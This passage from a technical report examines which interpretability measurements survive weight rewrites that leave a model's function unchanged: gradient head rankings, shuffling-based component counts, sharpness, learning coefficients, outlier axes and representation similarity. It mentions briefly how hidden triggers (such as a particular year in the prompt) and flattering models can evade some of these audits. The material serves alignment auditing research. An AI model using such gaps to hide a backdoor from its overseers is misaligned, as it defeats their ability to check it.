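We can carry a coordinate's index over to the copy if the rotation only reorders and flips the stream's coordinates. A general rotation mixes them, so coordinate 5 of the original has no single counterpart in the copy. The covariance row holds for the residual stream but not for a hidden layer, where multiplying a unit's activations by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. Even in the stream, if the model uses RMSNorm, we can multiply every vector by the same constant and leave the output unchanged, except for a small effect from the tiny number that the code adds to avoid dividing by zero. This rescales all the covariance eigenvalues equally, so their ratios are safer to use than their values.

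The products QᵀK and OV are the natural way to describe an attention head (papers that treat vectors as rows write them as W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O). *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes reformulating transformers entirely in terms of such products and inner products between token vectors. Rotating the residual stream by R turns QᵀK into R(QᵀK)Rᵀ, but the token vectors rotate too, so every attention score stays the same. François and Ravera caution that LayerNorm and position encodings reduce the symmetry of real transformers. With RoPE, for example, QᵀK gives only the score between a token and itself, and other pairs of tokens need QᵀΘK, where Θ is a rotation.

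Passing the rewriting test doesn't make a measurement informative about what a model represents. The gradient of the output with respect to the input passes because it depends only on the function the network computes. We could estimate it by changing the input slightly and observing the output, so it is a behavioural measurement. (For language models, researchers usually take the gradient with respect to a token's starting vector instead. That gradient rotates with the stream, although its inner product with the vector does not change.) An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what it takes from them. The products QᵀK and OV determine what a head does with any stream vector, but to interpret them we need to know what the directions in the stream represent. Covariance eigenvalues leave out the directions, so two models could have identical eigenvalues even though the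 strongest direction tracks the truth of a statement in one and the length of the sentence in the other. The effect of removing a head shows how much the output depends on that head, but not whether it handles refusals or commas.

### Ranking attention heads by gradient

The gradient of the loss measures how fast the training loss changes as each weight changes. Developers often treat a large gradient as a sign of importance, for instance when they rank attention heads to decide which to remove ("prune") to make a model smaller. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the function a model computes places no constraint on this ranking.

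Consider a single head, and multiply its query matrix Q by c while dividing its key matrix K by c. The attention scores stay the same. But if c is 10, the entries of Q are ten times larger, so adding 0.01 to one of them has a tenth of its former effect on the loss. The gradient for Q therefore shrinks by a factor of c, and the gradient for K grows by the same factor. Let a be the squared size of the original gradient for K, and b that of the original gradient for Q. The combined score S of the head then follows

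S(c)² = ac² + b/c².

With a = b = 1, the score is √2 ≈ 1.41 at c = 1 and √100.01 ≈ 10.0 at c = 10. Its minimum is √(2√(ab)), reached when the two terms are equal, and it has no maximum.

Each head has its own c, so we can set the scores separately. Suppose a second head has a = b = 9. Its score is √18 ≈ 4.24, higher than the first head's 1.41. Rescaling the first head by c = 10 reverses the order without changing the model's outputs. The same method works for any number of heads with nonzero gradients. We assign the heads target scores in the order we want, all above every head's minimum, and solve the formula for each c. Kim uses this method to prove that every ranking is attainable, and therefore every list of "the k most important heads". In models with grouped-query attention, the result applies to groups instead of single heads. Kim also applied the method to a layer of DistilBERT, a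 small language model. Scales between about 0.16 and 4.5 reversed the ranking of all 12 heads and changed no output score by more than 0.00001.

The theorem allows scales chosen to cause trouble, so Kim also measured the effects of several preset strengths of rescaling. In each audit, Kim rewrote a model, checked that its outputs were the same, and then compared the gradient scores and the decisions based on them. In 66 audits of single layers in text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rewriting was 1/3, meaning that rewriting typically replaced two of the three heads that looked most important.

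The consequences can be large. Kim ran 14 tests that pruned the 15% of heads with the lowest scores across a whole classifier. In the most extreme case, an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the list of 22 heads from the original trained weights differed in only four places from the list from the rewritten copy. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with the original list, about as good as guessing, and 94.84% with the list from the rewritten copy. The ranking was therefore already unreliable before the weights were rewritten.

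That case is the worst of the 14. When Kim pruned only the three lowest-ranked heads of one layer, the gap in accuracy never exceeded 1.47 percentage points. The amount of rescaling also matters. Across 324 audits of DistilBERT, the average overlap between the top-three lists was 0.79 after mild rescaling and 0.51 after aggressive rescaling. Public models seem to be close to balanced already, since factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to equalize the paired matrices in the eight that Kim examined. But even mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 points in one test on recognising paraphrases. This can happen unintentionally, because some common compression methods rescale or rotate a model's weights before rounding or deleting them. If a developer compresses a model in this way and then prunes it by gradient, the compression affects which heads are pruned. For the same reason, a requirement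 such as "the heads with the largest gradients on harmful prompts must be the ones that trigger refusal" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales.

Kim tests or derives several replacements:

- Remove each head in turn and measure how far the outputs move. This takes one extra run of the model per head.
- Multiply the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient. Rescaling makes one of them larger by a factor of c and the other smaller by the same factor, so the product doesn't change.
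- Rescale every head so that its paired matrices have equal norms, and compute the gradients afterwards.
- Measure the gradient with respect to a product of two matrices instead of with respect to each matrix. This score survives every invertible change of basis between the two, and not only rescaling.

The first three gave identical top-three lists in all 66 audits. But the second and third protect only against rescaling, and the third amounts to a convention about which copy of the model to measure. The fourth scores a product as a whole, so it can't rank the coordinates inside it. Kim also points out that after balancing, both copies give the same heads to prune, but those can still be the wrong heads.

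Removal experiments are only as well defined as the part they remove. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix by adding a product BA, and some methods try to shrink the adapter by deleting a column of B together with the matching row of A. If B and A are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, deleting the first pair removes a matrix whose only non-zero entry is 1. If B instead has the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), and A has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 1), BA is still the identity, but deleting the first pair removes a matrix with non-zero entries 1 and −10, which is about ten times as large. Kim proves that the size of the deleted part can take any value from the smallest non-zero singular value of BA upwards. Deleting a whole attention head avoids this problem because no change of basis inside a head mixes it with other heads.

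### Counting components by shuffling

The quantity measured in Kim's audit depends on the coordinates. The shuffling method that Karasan tested measures an invariant quantity, but compares it with a chance level that causes the artifact.

The method, called parallel analysis, starts with the covariance matrix of a set of activation vectors. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the principal components of the data. The method counts a component as real if its eigenvalue exceeds the chance level set by the shuffled data. Shuffling preserves the variance of each coordinate but breaks the links between coordinates. Karasan proves that the shuffled covariance matrix is, on average, the original matrix with every off-diagonal entry set to zero.

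Rotating activations preserves the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix but can change its diagonal. For example, if two-dimensional activations vary only along the first axis, with a variance of 4, rotating them by 45 degrees changes the diagonal from (4, 0) to (2, 2), while the eigenvalues remain 4 and 0.

| | Original axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the covariance matrix | (4, 0) and (0, 0) | (2, 2) and (2, 2) |
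| Eigenvalues | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Diagonal | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Largest eigenvalue after shuffling | 4 | Slightly above 2 |
| Components counted | 0 | 1 |

In the original axes, shuffling has no effect on the variances because only one coordinate varies. The real eigenvalue of 4 therefore equals the chance level, and the method finds no component. After the rotation, shuffling breaks the link between two coordinates that had moved together. With 192 tokens, the largest shuffled eigenvalue would exceed about 2.3 only one time in twenty, so the real value of 4 is well above chance.

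Karasan's experiment used five language models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. It measured activations at three depths in each model, on passages from financial filings, scientific papers and general-knowledge documents, cut to at most 192 tokens. For every model, Karasan generated five changes of basis that its normalization allows and checked that the outputs stayed the same. The cleanest version used the four models with RMSNorm and processed the activations only by subtracting the mean from each coordinate. The eigenvalues then agreed up to rounding error, and both copies used the same random shuffles, so the changed counts for 1,141 of the 1,200 passages must come from the chance level.

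Most of the changes were small. In the full procedure, the typical count fell from 39 to 37 after the rewriting, and half of all counts moved by two or fewer. The changes mattered because the procedure turned each count into a score and compared it with a fixed threshold. The full procedure also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, but this doesn't solve the problem. Although it makes all the diagonal entries equal in every basis, it too works coordinate by coordinate, so the eigenvalues of the real data still change when the axes rotate.

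According to another of Karasan's theorems, a better shuffling method can't solve the problem. A method that builds its chance level from the activations alone can't preserve the exact distribution of every coordinate, respond consistently to every rotation and also remove the correlations between coordinates. One option is to give up the exact distributions and compare the data with random vectors that vary equally in all directions. Karasan instead replaced the shuffling procedure with two scores computed from inner products between token vectors, which rotations preserve. These scores changed by less than 0.0000001 under the rewritings. Their median results for telling passages with the relevant evidence from passages without it were 0.70 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. The shuffling method reached 0.70, and the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, a purely behavioural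 score, reached 0.69. Invariance therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this task, but it didn't improve it much either.

The study used small models, and the cleanest version of the experiment used only one rotation per model. The rotations also tended to spread variance evenly over the coordinates, which may explain why counts fell about four times as often as they rose. Other rotations could shift the counts differently. More importantly, Karasan shows that the count is not a property of the function a model computes, but it might still be informative about how the model was trained if training gives the original axes a special role.

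### How sharp is a minimum?

Researchers had already met this problem when measuring the training loss. Many expected a network to do better on new data if training ended at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change, than at a sharp one, where it rises quickly. The usual measures of sharpness, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) or the determinant, come from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. According to Pal and Rai, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the units of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes.

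A network with a single hidden unit shows how the trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose the network computes c·ReLU(ax) and its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is (ca − 1)². Any positive a and c with ca = 1 fit the example perfectly, and the diagonal entries of the Hessian are then 2c² and 2a². The trace is 4 when a = c = 1 and 200.02 when a = 10 and c = 0.1, although the network computes the same function in both cases. The two minima therefore generalize identically, so the claim that flat minima generalize better can't be true of this measure without further conditions.

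*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) attributes the inconsistency to leaving out the *metric*, the rule for measuring distances between settings of the weights, rather than to sharpness itself. By default, a change of 0.1 counts the same for every weight, which corresponds to a metric G equal to the identity matrix. Changing the coordinates requires converting the metric too, much as switching from metres to centimetres requires converting every length. The paper replaces the Hessian H with G⁻¹H and proves that the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H don't depend on the coordinates.

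In the example, the rewriting multiplies a by 10 and divides c by 10. The converted metric has 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal, so the trace of G⁻¹H is 0.02/0.01 + 200/100 = 4, the same as before.

The calculation works only because we know which copy came first. An auditor given only the second set of weights would start from the default metric and get 200.02. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They distinguish a change of coordinates, which gives one point two descriptions, from a symmetry, which connects two different points that compute the same function, and they leave symmetries to later work. They also stress that every metric becomes consistent if converted properly, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over another. But the choice does affect the result. Using a metric derived from the training algorithm Adam, they found that Adam reaches much sharper minima than plain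 gradient descent.

A metric computed from the model's behaviour would need no record. The *Fisher metric* measures the distance between two settings of the weights by how much the model's output probabilities differ. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that a sharpness measure based on it keeps its value under a smooth rewriting that preserves the function. But a rescaling doesn't change the outputs, so the Fisher metric gives it a length of zero and the matrix G has no inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues note that practitioners usually add a small constant to make G invertible, which means the metric no longer exactly measures differences in the outputs.

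The Hessian has a similar defect. In the example, its off-diagonal entries are both 2, so its determinant is 2·2 − 2·2 = 0. The determinant is zero because the loss stays at zero along the curve ca = 1. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) proves that the determinant is zero in every non-trivial ReLU network whose weights reproduce the true function, and concludes that formulas that divide by it are invalid there.

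Even if these problems were fixed, a flatness measure would still describe only how the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. A model that has learned to answer honestly and one that has learned to flatter its users could sit in equally flat minima of their respective losses.

### Counting the directions that matter

Weight changes that don't affect the output cause problems for measures of sharpness. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies these changes directly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define a measure of how complex a trained network is. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

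If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In general, λ is half the number of weights when the loss rises quadratically in every direction. It is smaller if the loss is constant or rises more slowly than quadratically in some directions. In the network c·ReLU(ax), the loss is below ε in a narrow band along the curve ca = 1. The width of the band is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, because only one of the two directions affects the loss. The band is narrower around a = 10, c = 0.1 than around a = c = 1, but it shrinks at the same rate in both places. The coefficient survives rescaling, unlike the trace of the Hessian, because a smooth, reversible change of the weights can stretch volumes by some factor but can't change the exponent λ. Lau and colleagues prove this for all such changes.

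Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random near their trained values and recording the average rise in loss. With n training examples, the estimate is n/log n times that rise. To keep the weights from drifting, they add a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the starting point. This distance counts every weight equally, so the estimate could depend on the coordinates even though the coefficient does not. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested for this by varying the scale of the weights in ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant within statistical error, provided that the random steps were suitably preconditioned, meaning adjusted to the different scales of the weights.

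The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear functions, where the exact coefficients are known. For an image classifier, Lau and colleagues had no exact values to check against, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share most of their set-up. An auditor therefore can't learn much from one model's estimate alone.

Redundant parts are a problem for the local learning coefficient too. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂² and the correct output is always zero, so that the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the coefficient is 1/4. At w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the loss near the minimum behaves like w₁², so the coefficient is 1/2. Both settings compute the same function, but no smooth, reversible change that preserves the loss maps the area around one to the area around the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.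 The coefficient therefore depends on how a function is implemented as well as on the function itself. This could be an advantage for an internal target, since two implementations of the same behaviour may differ in ways that matter, but it also means that the invariance doesn't extend beyond the standard list of symmetries.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to use this theory to find structure inside networks, and they see three obstacles:

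- Two networks can have the same average loss while giving different answers, and the coefficient would treat them as equivalent.
- The coefficient is defined only at a minimum, but developers often stop training before they reach one.
- It covers only weight changes with exactly no effect, whereas trained networks contain some noise that nobody needs to explain.

They remove the first two by replacing the training loss with a *behavioural loss*, which is the average squared difference between the altered and original networks' outputs over the training data. This loss is zero at the original weights, and zero elsewhere only if the outputs agree on all the training data. They handle the third by measuring the exponent at a chosen ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero. Twice this exponent is the network's *effective parameter count*. If 30 of a network's 100 weights have no effect and the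 other 70 raise the loss quadratically, the exponent is 35 and the effective count is 70.

The count depends on ε. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight w and the loss k²w² + w⁴, where k is small. If k = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. When ε is far above 0.0001, the fourth power dominates and the effective count is 1/2. When ε is far below it, the square dominates and the count is 1. How to choose ε is an open problem, and they suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied. The choice is delicate for alignment because a hidden trigger that changes the output on one training input in a million barely affects the average loss, so a large ε would classify it as noise. A trigger that never occurs in the training data, such as a particular year in the prompt, has no effect on the behavioural loss.

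An effective parameter count doesn't show which structures create the freedom to change weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues also look for these structures and identify three. The first is linear dependence between activations. If unit 3 always equals the sum of units 1 and 2 on the data, the next layer can get the same information from unit 3 or from the other two, so its weights can shift between them. The second is linear dependence between the gradients that flow back to a layer, and the third is a set of ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs. From the first two they derive the *Interaction Basis*, a set of coordinates for each layer that doesn't depend on how the network uses these freedoms. They offer some evidence that the parts of a network interact more sparsely in these coordinates, which would make the network easier to understand.

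This method gets closer to what a network represents than an eigenvalue or an exponent does, because it gives researchers particular directions to examine. They still have to find out what each direction stands for, and the method depends on the data they use. Two activations that are linearly dependent across the training data may lose that relationship on an unusual prompt. The method would also omit a direction that is inactive throughout the data, even if a hidden trigger activates it.

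## Why do trained models favour some axes?

Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the output, so in theory the axes are arbitrary. Yet in trained transformers, a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. Elhage and colleagues cite measurements by Tim Dettmers in which these outliers were up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate.

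To see why this is surprising, take a stream vector with 1,280 coordinates, one of which is 20 while the others are all 1 or −1. A random rotation preserves the vector's length but spreads it over all the axes, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1.15 and the largest is about 4. If models' strong directions were random relative to the axes, we would not expect a coordinate as large as 20.

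The two facts are compatible because the symmetry is a property of the function that a finished network computes, while the outliers come from the training process, which can affect some axes differently from others.

### Ruling out the architecture

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for values drawn from a bell curve, and higher if a few values are extreme. In the example above, it is about 73 before the rotation and about 3 after it. In their 200-million-parameter model, it was far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

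They first suspected LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any rotated coordinates. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

The second possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add very large and very small numbers, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished model. Its loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One used the same rotation throughout and the other a different one each time. Both trained as well as the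 original, and neither had outliers in the stream.

In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers' weights use. The model with many rotations showed only faint traces of them, which suggests that large outliers build up only when the layers share a set of axes. Because the outliers followed the weights' coordinates, Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were caused by Adam, the *optimizer* that turned gradients into weight changes. They did not claim to have proved this, because they had eliminated the alternatives without trying another optimizer.

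### Why Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a fixed multiple η of the gradient from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and subtracts η·m/√v. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as a weight with large ones.

On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, 1 or −1. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Adam moves the weights in proportion to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54). Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1), but in the original axes this is (1.41, 0).

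| Step, in original axes and divided by −η | Computed in the original axes | Computed in the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry. Squaring and then rotating generally gives a different result from rotating and then squaring, so Adam's step rotates with the gradient only when the rotation just reorders coordinates and flips their signs. The Muon optimizer's step rotates with the gradient under any rotation. Muon writes the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and steps along UVᵀ, so it never rescales individual entries.

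Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had the queries and keys in each head rotated differently. Under Adam, the two models separated at the first step, by about four orders of magnitude more than a control pair whose starting weights differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query-key products differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same point about rotations of the residual stream. So two copies that pass the rewriting test can start to behave differently if a developer gives both the same further training with Adam.

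This explains why axes matter to Adam, but not why a few coordinates grow so large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) studies the most extreme outliers, which usually occur at the first token of a text. Attention heads tend to attend to this token when nothing else is relevant, so gradients from many later tokens accumulate there. A large vector at that position shrinks these gradients, because normalization divides by the vector's size.

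Training also includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In Pythia, a family of public language models, the raw gradients pushed the large coordinates up with a strength of about 0.0001, far less than the decay of 0.01. After Adam's division by √v, the push exceeded the decay. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why some large coordinates persist despite the decay and others collapse.

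### Training without outliers

If Adam causes the outliers, a different optimizer should prevent them. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) used several optimizers to train 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. All the models in the table have a single normalization scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Lower perplexity means better text prediction.

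| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also divides by √v) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam gives the most telling result because it differs from Adam only in its axes. With OrthoAdam, the outliers vanished and perplexity barely changed. The contrast between Adam and SGD also holds at equal loss in a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Adam pushed the model's kurtosis above 100, whereas SGD with momentum kept it near 3 but needed about 16 times as many steps.

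Adam is not the only cause. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own normalization gain, kurtosis rose to 381. That makes sense, because separate gains also single out the axes. Restoring the ordinary softmax instead raised kurtosis to 323, which is harder to explain, since softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, likewise found outliers with every type of normalization they tried, including one with no learned gains. They reduced the outliers by removing the normalization layers or by using SOAP, an optimizer that rescales gradients along directions computed from the gradients.

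Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested these remedies at larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon alone. It fell to 0.04 when they combined Muon with a single normalization scale and a learned matrix that spreads out the token embeddings. They still trained the embeddings themselves with Adam. The average score on ten benchmarks was almost the same with this recipe (41.4) as with Adam (41.5), so a model can perform about as well without the outliers. The recipe also prevented outliers in a longer run of a trillion tokens.

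The evidence for fine-tuning is weaker. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small, and kurtosis was higher with Muon on at least one other benchmark.

### Axes that the activation function fixes

Inside a feed-forward layer, by contrast, the nonlinear function fixes the neurons' axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says that such a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it.

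In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) studied how much these axes matter and whether they recur in other training runs. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy, they rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it, then repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

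Brown and colleagues tested whether the axes recur by training pairs of networks from different random starting weights and pairing up their neurons to maximise the total correlation. Even with the best pairing, the networks were far from matching, and making them up to 32 times wider hardly helped. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So although the activation function makes the axes special, it does not determine which feature ends up on which axis, or whether a given feature gets an axis.

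*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes of different vision networks align better than chance, even across architectures and datasets. This and the previous result can both be true, because neurons in separate networks can resemble each other more than they would after a random rotation and still be far from a one-to-one match.

Brown and colleagues found that neurons in the later layers of two networks correlate much better if the networks share the same frozen early layers. Sharing two blocks was enough in the models they tested. A developer can therefore make neurons comparable across networks, but only by planning for it before training.

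### Rotating a finished model

A privileged basis in the residual stream reflects the model's training and stored weights, not the function it computes. We can change a trained model's weights to rotate the stream, which erases the favoured axes but leaves the output the same. Rotating neurons behind a nonlinear function generally changes the output, so their favoured axes do belong to the model.

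Engineers routinely rotate models to remove outliers, which make it hard to store a model's numbers with few bits. The scale has to stretch to fit the largest value, so the small values lose precision. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates trained Llama models without changing their output, then rounds everything to 4 bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rounding raised perplexity by at most 0.47.

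Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, and it worked as before. Some posts nevertheless suggest that trained models can't be rotated. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda describes the rotation symmetry and then says that trained models don't work that way, citing the privileged basis that Elhage and colleagues found. The outliers show that training broke the symmetry when it arrived at one particular set of weights, but they don't show that the rotated weights compute anything different.

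*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains less well in rotated axes, especially if the rotation mixes weights from across the whole network rather than only within each layer. The result concerns how efficiently Adam learns, and it doesn't restrict rotating the trained model.

Rotation doesn't remove everything associated with an outlier. The first token's vector keeps its length, and there is still a direction in which it is large, although that direction no longer lies along an axis. McClendon and colleagues found that the shrinking of gradients depends on the length of the whole vector, which rotation preserves. Deleting the vector's largest coordinate changed its length by only about 5%, and the gradient changed in proportion.

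### What a favoured axis can be used for

A favoured axis is a good place to start looking for structure. A layer with 3,072 neurons has only 3,072 neuron axes to inspect, but infinitely many possible directions. In the residual stream, an outlier coordinate can lead researchers to a mechanism such as the one at the first token. It can also be evidence of how the model was trained. The absence of outliers is weaker evidence, because a developer may have trained the model with Adam and rotated it afterwards.

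For defining an alignment target, a favoured axis in the stream is unsuitable. McClendon and colleagues list the three largest outlier coordinates in three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed:

- 357, 130 and 966
- 110, 345 and 27
- 424, 584 and 216

The three winning coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000 in training, and in such models the same coordinates stand out whatever the text. A limit on coordinate 357 in the first version would still constrain something else in the other two versions, and in a rotated copy of the first, even though these coordinates look like a stable property of the model. The size of an outlier is not a reliable target either. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), two learning rates gave nearly the same perplexity (10.1 and 10.2), but the largest activations were 3,818 and 2,723.

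If a favoured axis matters for behaviour, an auditor can restate the finding in terms of a direction. The value of coordinate 357 is the inner product of the activation vector h with a vector e that has a 1 in position 357 and zeros elsewhere. After a rotation R, the inner product of Rh and Re has the same value. The auditor then has to justify the choice of direction, and the fact that it originally lay along an axis does not justify it.

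A direction's role in the computation is a better reason to single it out. The final matrix of a language model compares the stream with one vector for each vocabulary item, and these vectors rotate along with the stream. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) argues that they supply privileged directions in an otherwise arbitrary space. In small GPT-2-style models, turning the attention heads' value vectors by 10 degrees towards these output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. The ratio fell to 1.05 when Oskin stopped the heads from mixing information between tokens, so the directions matter because of the mixing. By contrast, when Oskin chose a random basis for the model's intermediate computations before training, the trained model used that basis with no loss of quality.

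Guda ranks the directions at right angles to the predicted token's vector by how much the activations vary along them. In ten models, scrambling the most variable of these directions changed the next token for 64% of prompts, whereas scrambling random directions typically had no effect until about 23 tokens later. This privilege survives rotation because the token's vector rotates too. However, Guda has not yet checked whether another token's vector would give a similar ranking, so the predicted token may not be what makes these directions special.

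## Do models that behave alike share their representations?

Neurons are a poor basis for the retraining test, since separately trained image classifiers were far from matching even under the best pairing of their neurons. But two networks could still represent the same information in the same way along different directions. A standard written for one model would then apply to the other once someone found the map between their representations.

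### How to compare two representations

Suppose we run two networks on the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. The coordinates of the two layers don't correspond, so researchers often compare the relations between inputs instead. The *Gram matrix* has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of the activation vectors for two inputs. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change it, because rotations preserve inner products.

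*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) reduces two Gram matrices to a single score. It subtracts the average activation vector from each network's activations, computes the Gram matrices K and L, and returns

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The CKA score is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other. Karasan notes that CKA ignores rotations and a uniform rescaling of all activations.

Given matrices A and B that hold two networks' activations, with one row per input, a *Procrustes fit* finds the rotation or reflection R that makes AR as close as possible to B. The remaining error measures the difference that R doesn't account for. The fit returns some R even for unrelated networks, so it is evidence of a shared representation only if the error is small.

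*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is more permissive. It pairs directions in one network with directions in the other so that their values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then averages the correlations. The average is 1 whenever an invertible linear map connects the two representations, even if that map stretches some directions far more than others.

| Comparison | Result | Changes it ignores |
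|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix | A table of inner products | Rotations and reflections |
| CKA | A score from 0 to 1 | Rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform rescaling |
| Procrustes fit on centred activations | A rotation and a remaining error | Rotations, reflections, shifts |
| CCA | An average correlation from 0 to 1 | Shifts and any invertible linear map |

Researchers disagree about which changes a comparison should ignore. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, report that Simon Kornblith and colleagues argued for ignoring only rotations, because the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. Nielsen and colleagues would rather ignore exactly those changes that leave the model's output the same. None of the four comparisons meets that standard for a ReLU layer, where we can rescale single units without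 changing the output but cannot rotate them. Scores from the first three change under such a rescaling. CCA ignores the rescaling, but it also ignores rotations that would change what the network computes. CCA also needs a lot of data. With 512 coordinates and only 500 inputs, a linear map can usually match one network's activations exactly to any other's, so nearly every pair of networks gets a perfect score.

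### What rescaling one neuron does

The two-unit network from the start of this report, 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2), shows how much the Gram matrix can change while the function stays the same. For the inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the network's activation vectors are the same as the inputs. We then make two copies of the network and rescale one unit in each. In the first copy, the x1 unit is ten times as active and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. In the second, we rescale the x2 unit in the same way.

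| Inner product | Original | x1 unit times 10 | x2 unit times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In the original, C is equally similar to A and B. In one copy it looks almost identical to A, and in the other almost identical to B. The correlation between the two copies' columns is −0.48. Anyone comparing these networks by their Gram matrices would conclude that they organise the inputs in opposite ways, although they give the same output on every input.

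### Adding, duplicating and scaling

Marvin Theiss and colleagues generalise this example in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They study networks with one hidden layer and start from the fact that the Gram matrix is a sum with one term per neuron, Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ lists neuron j's activations on all the inputs. They call each vⱼ a feature, in a different sense from the features of an SAE.

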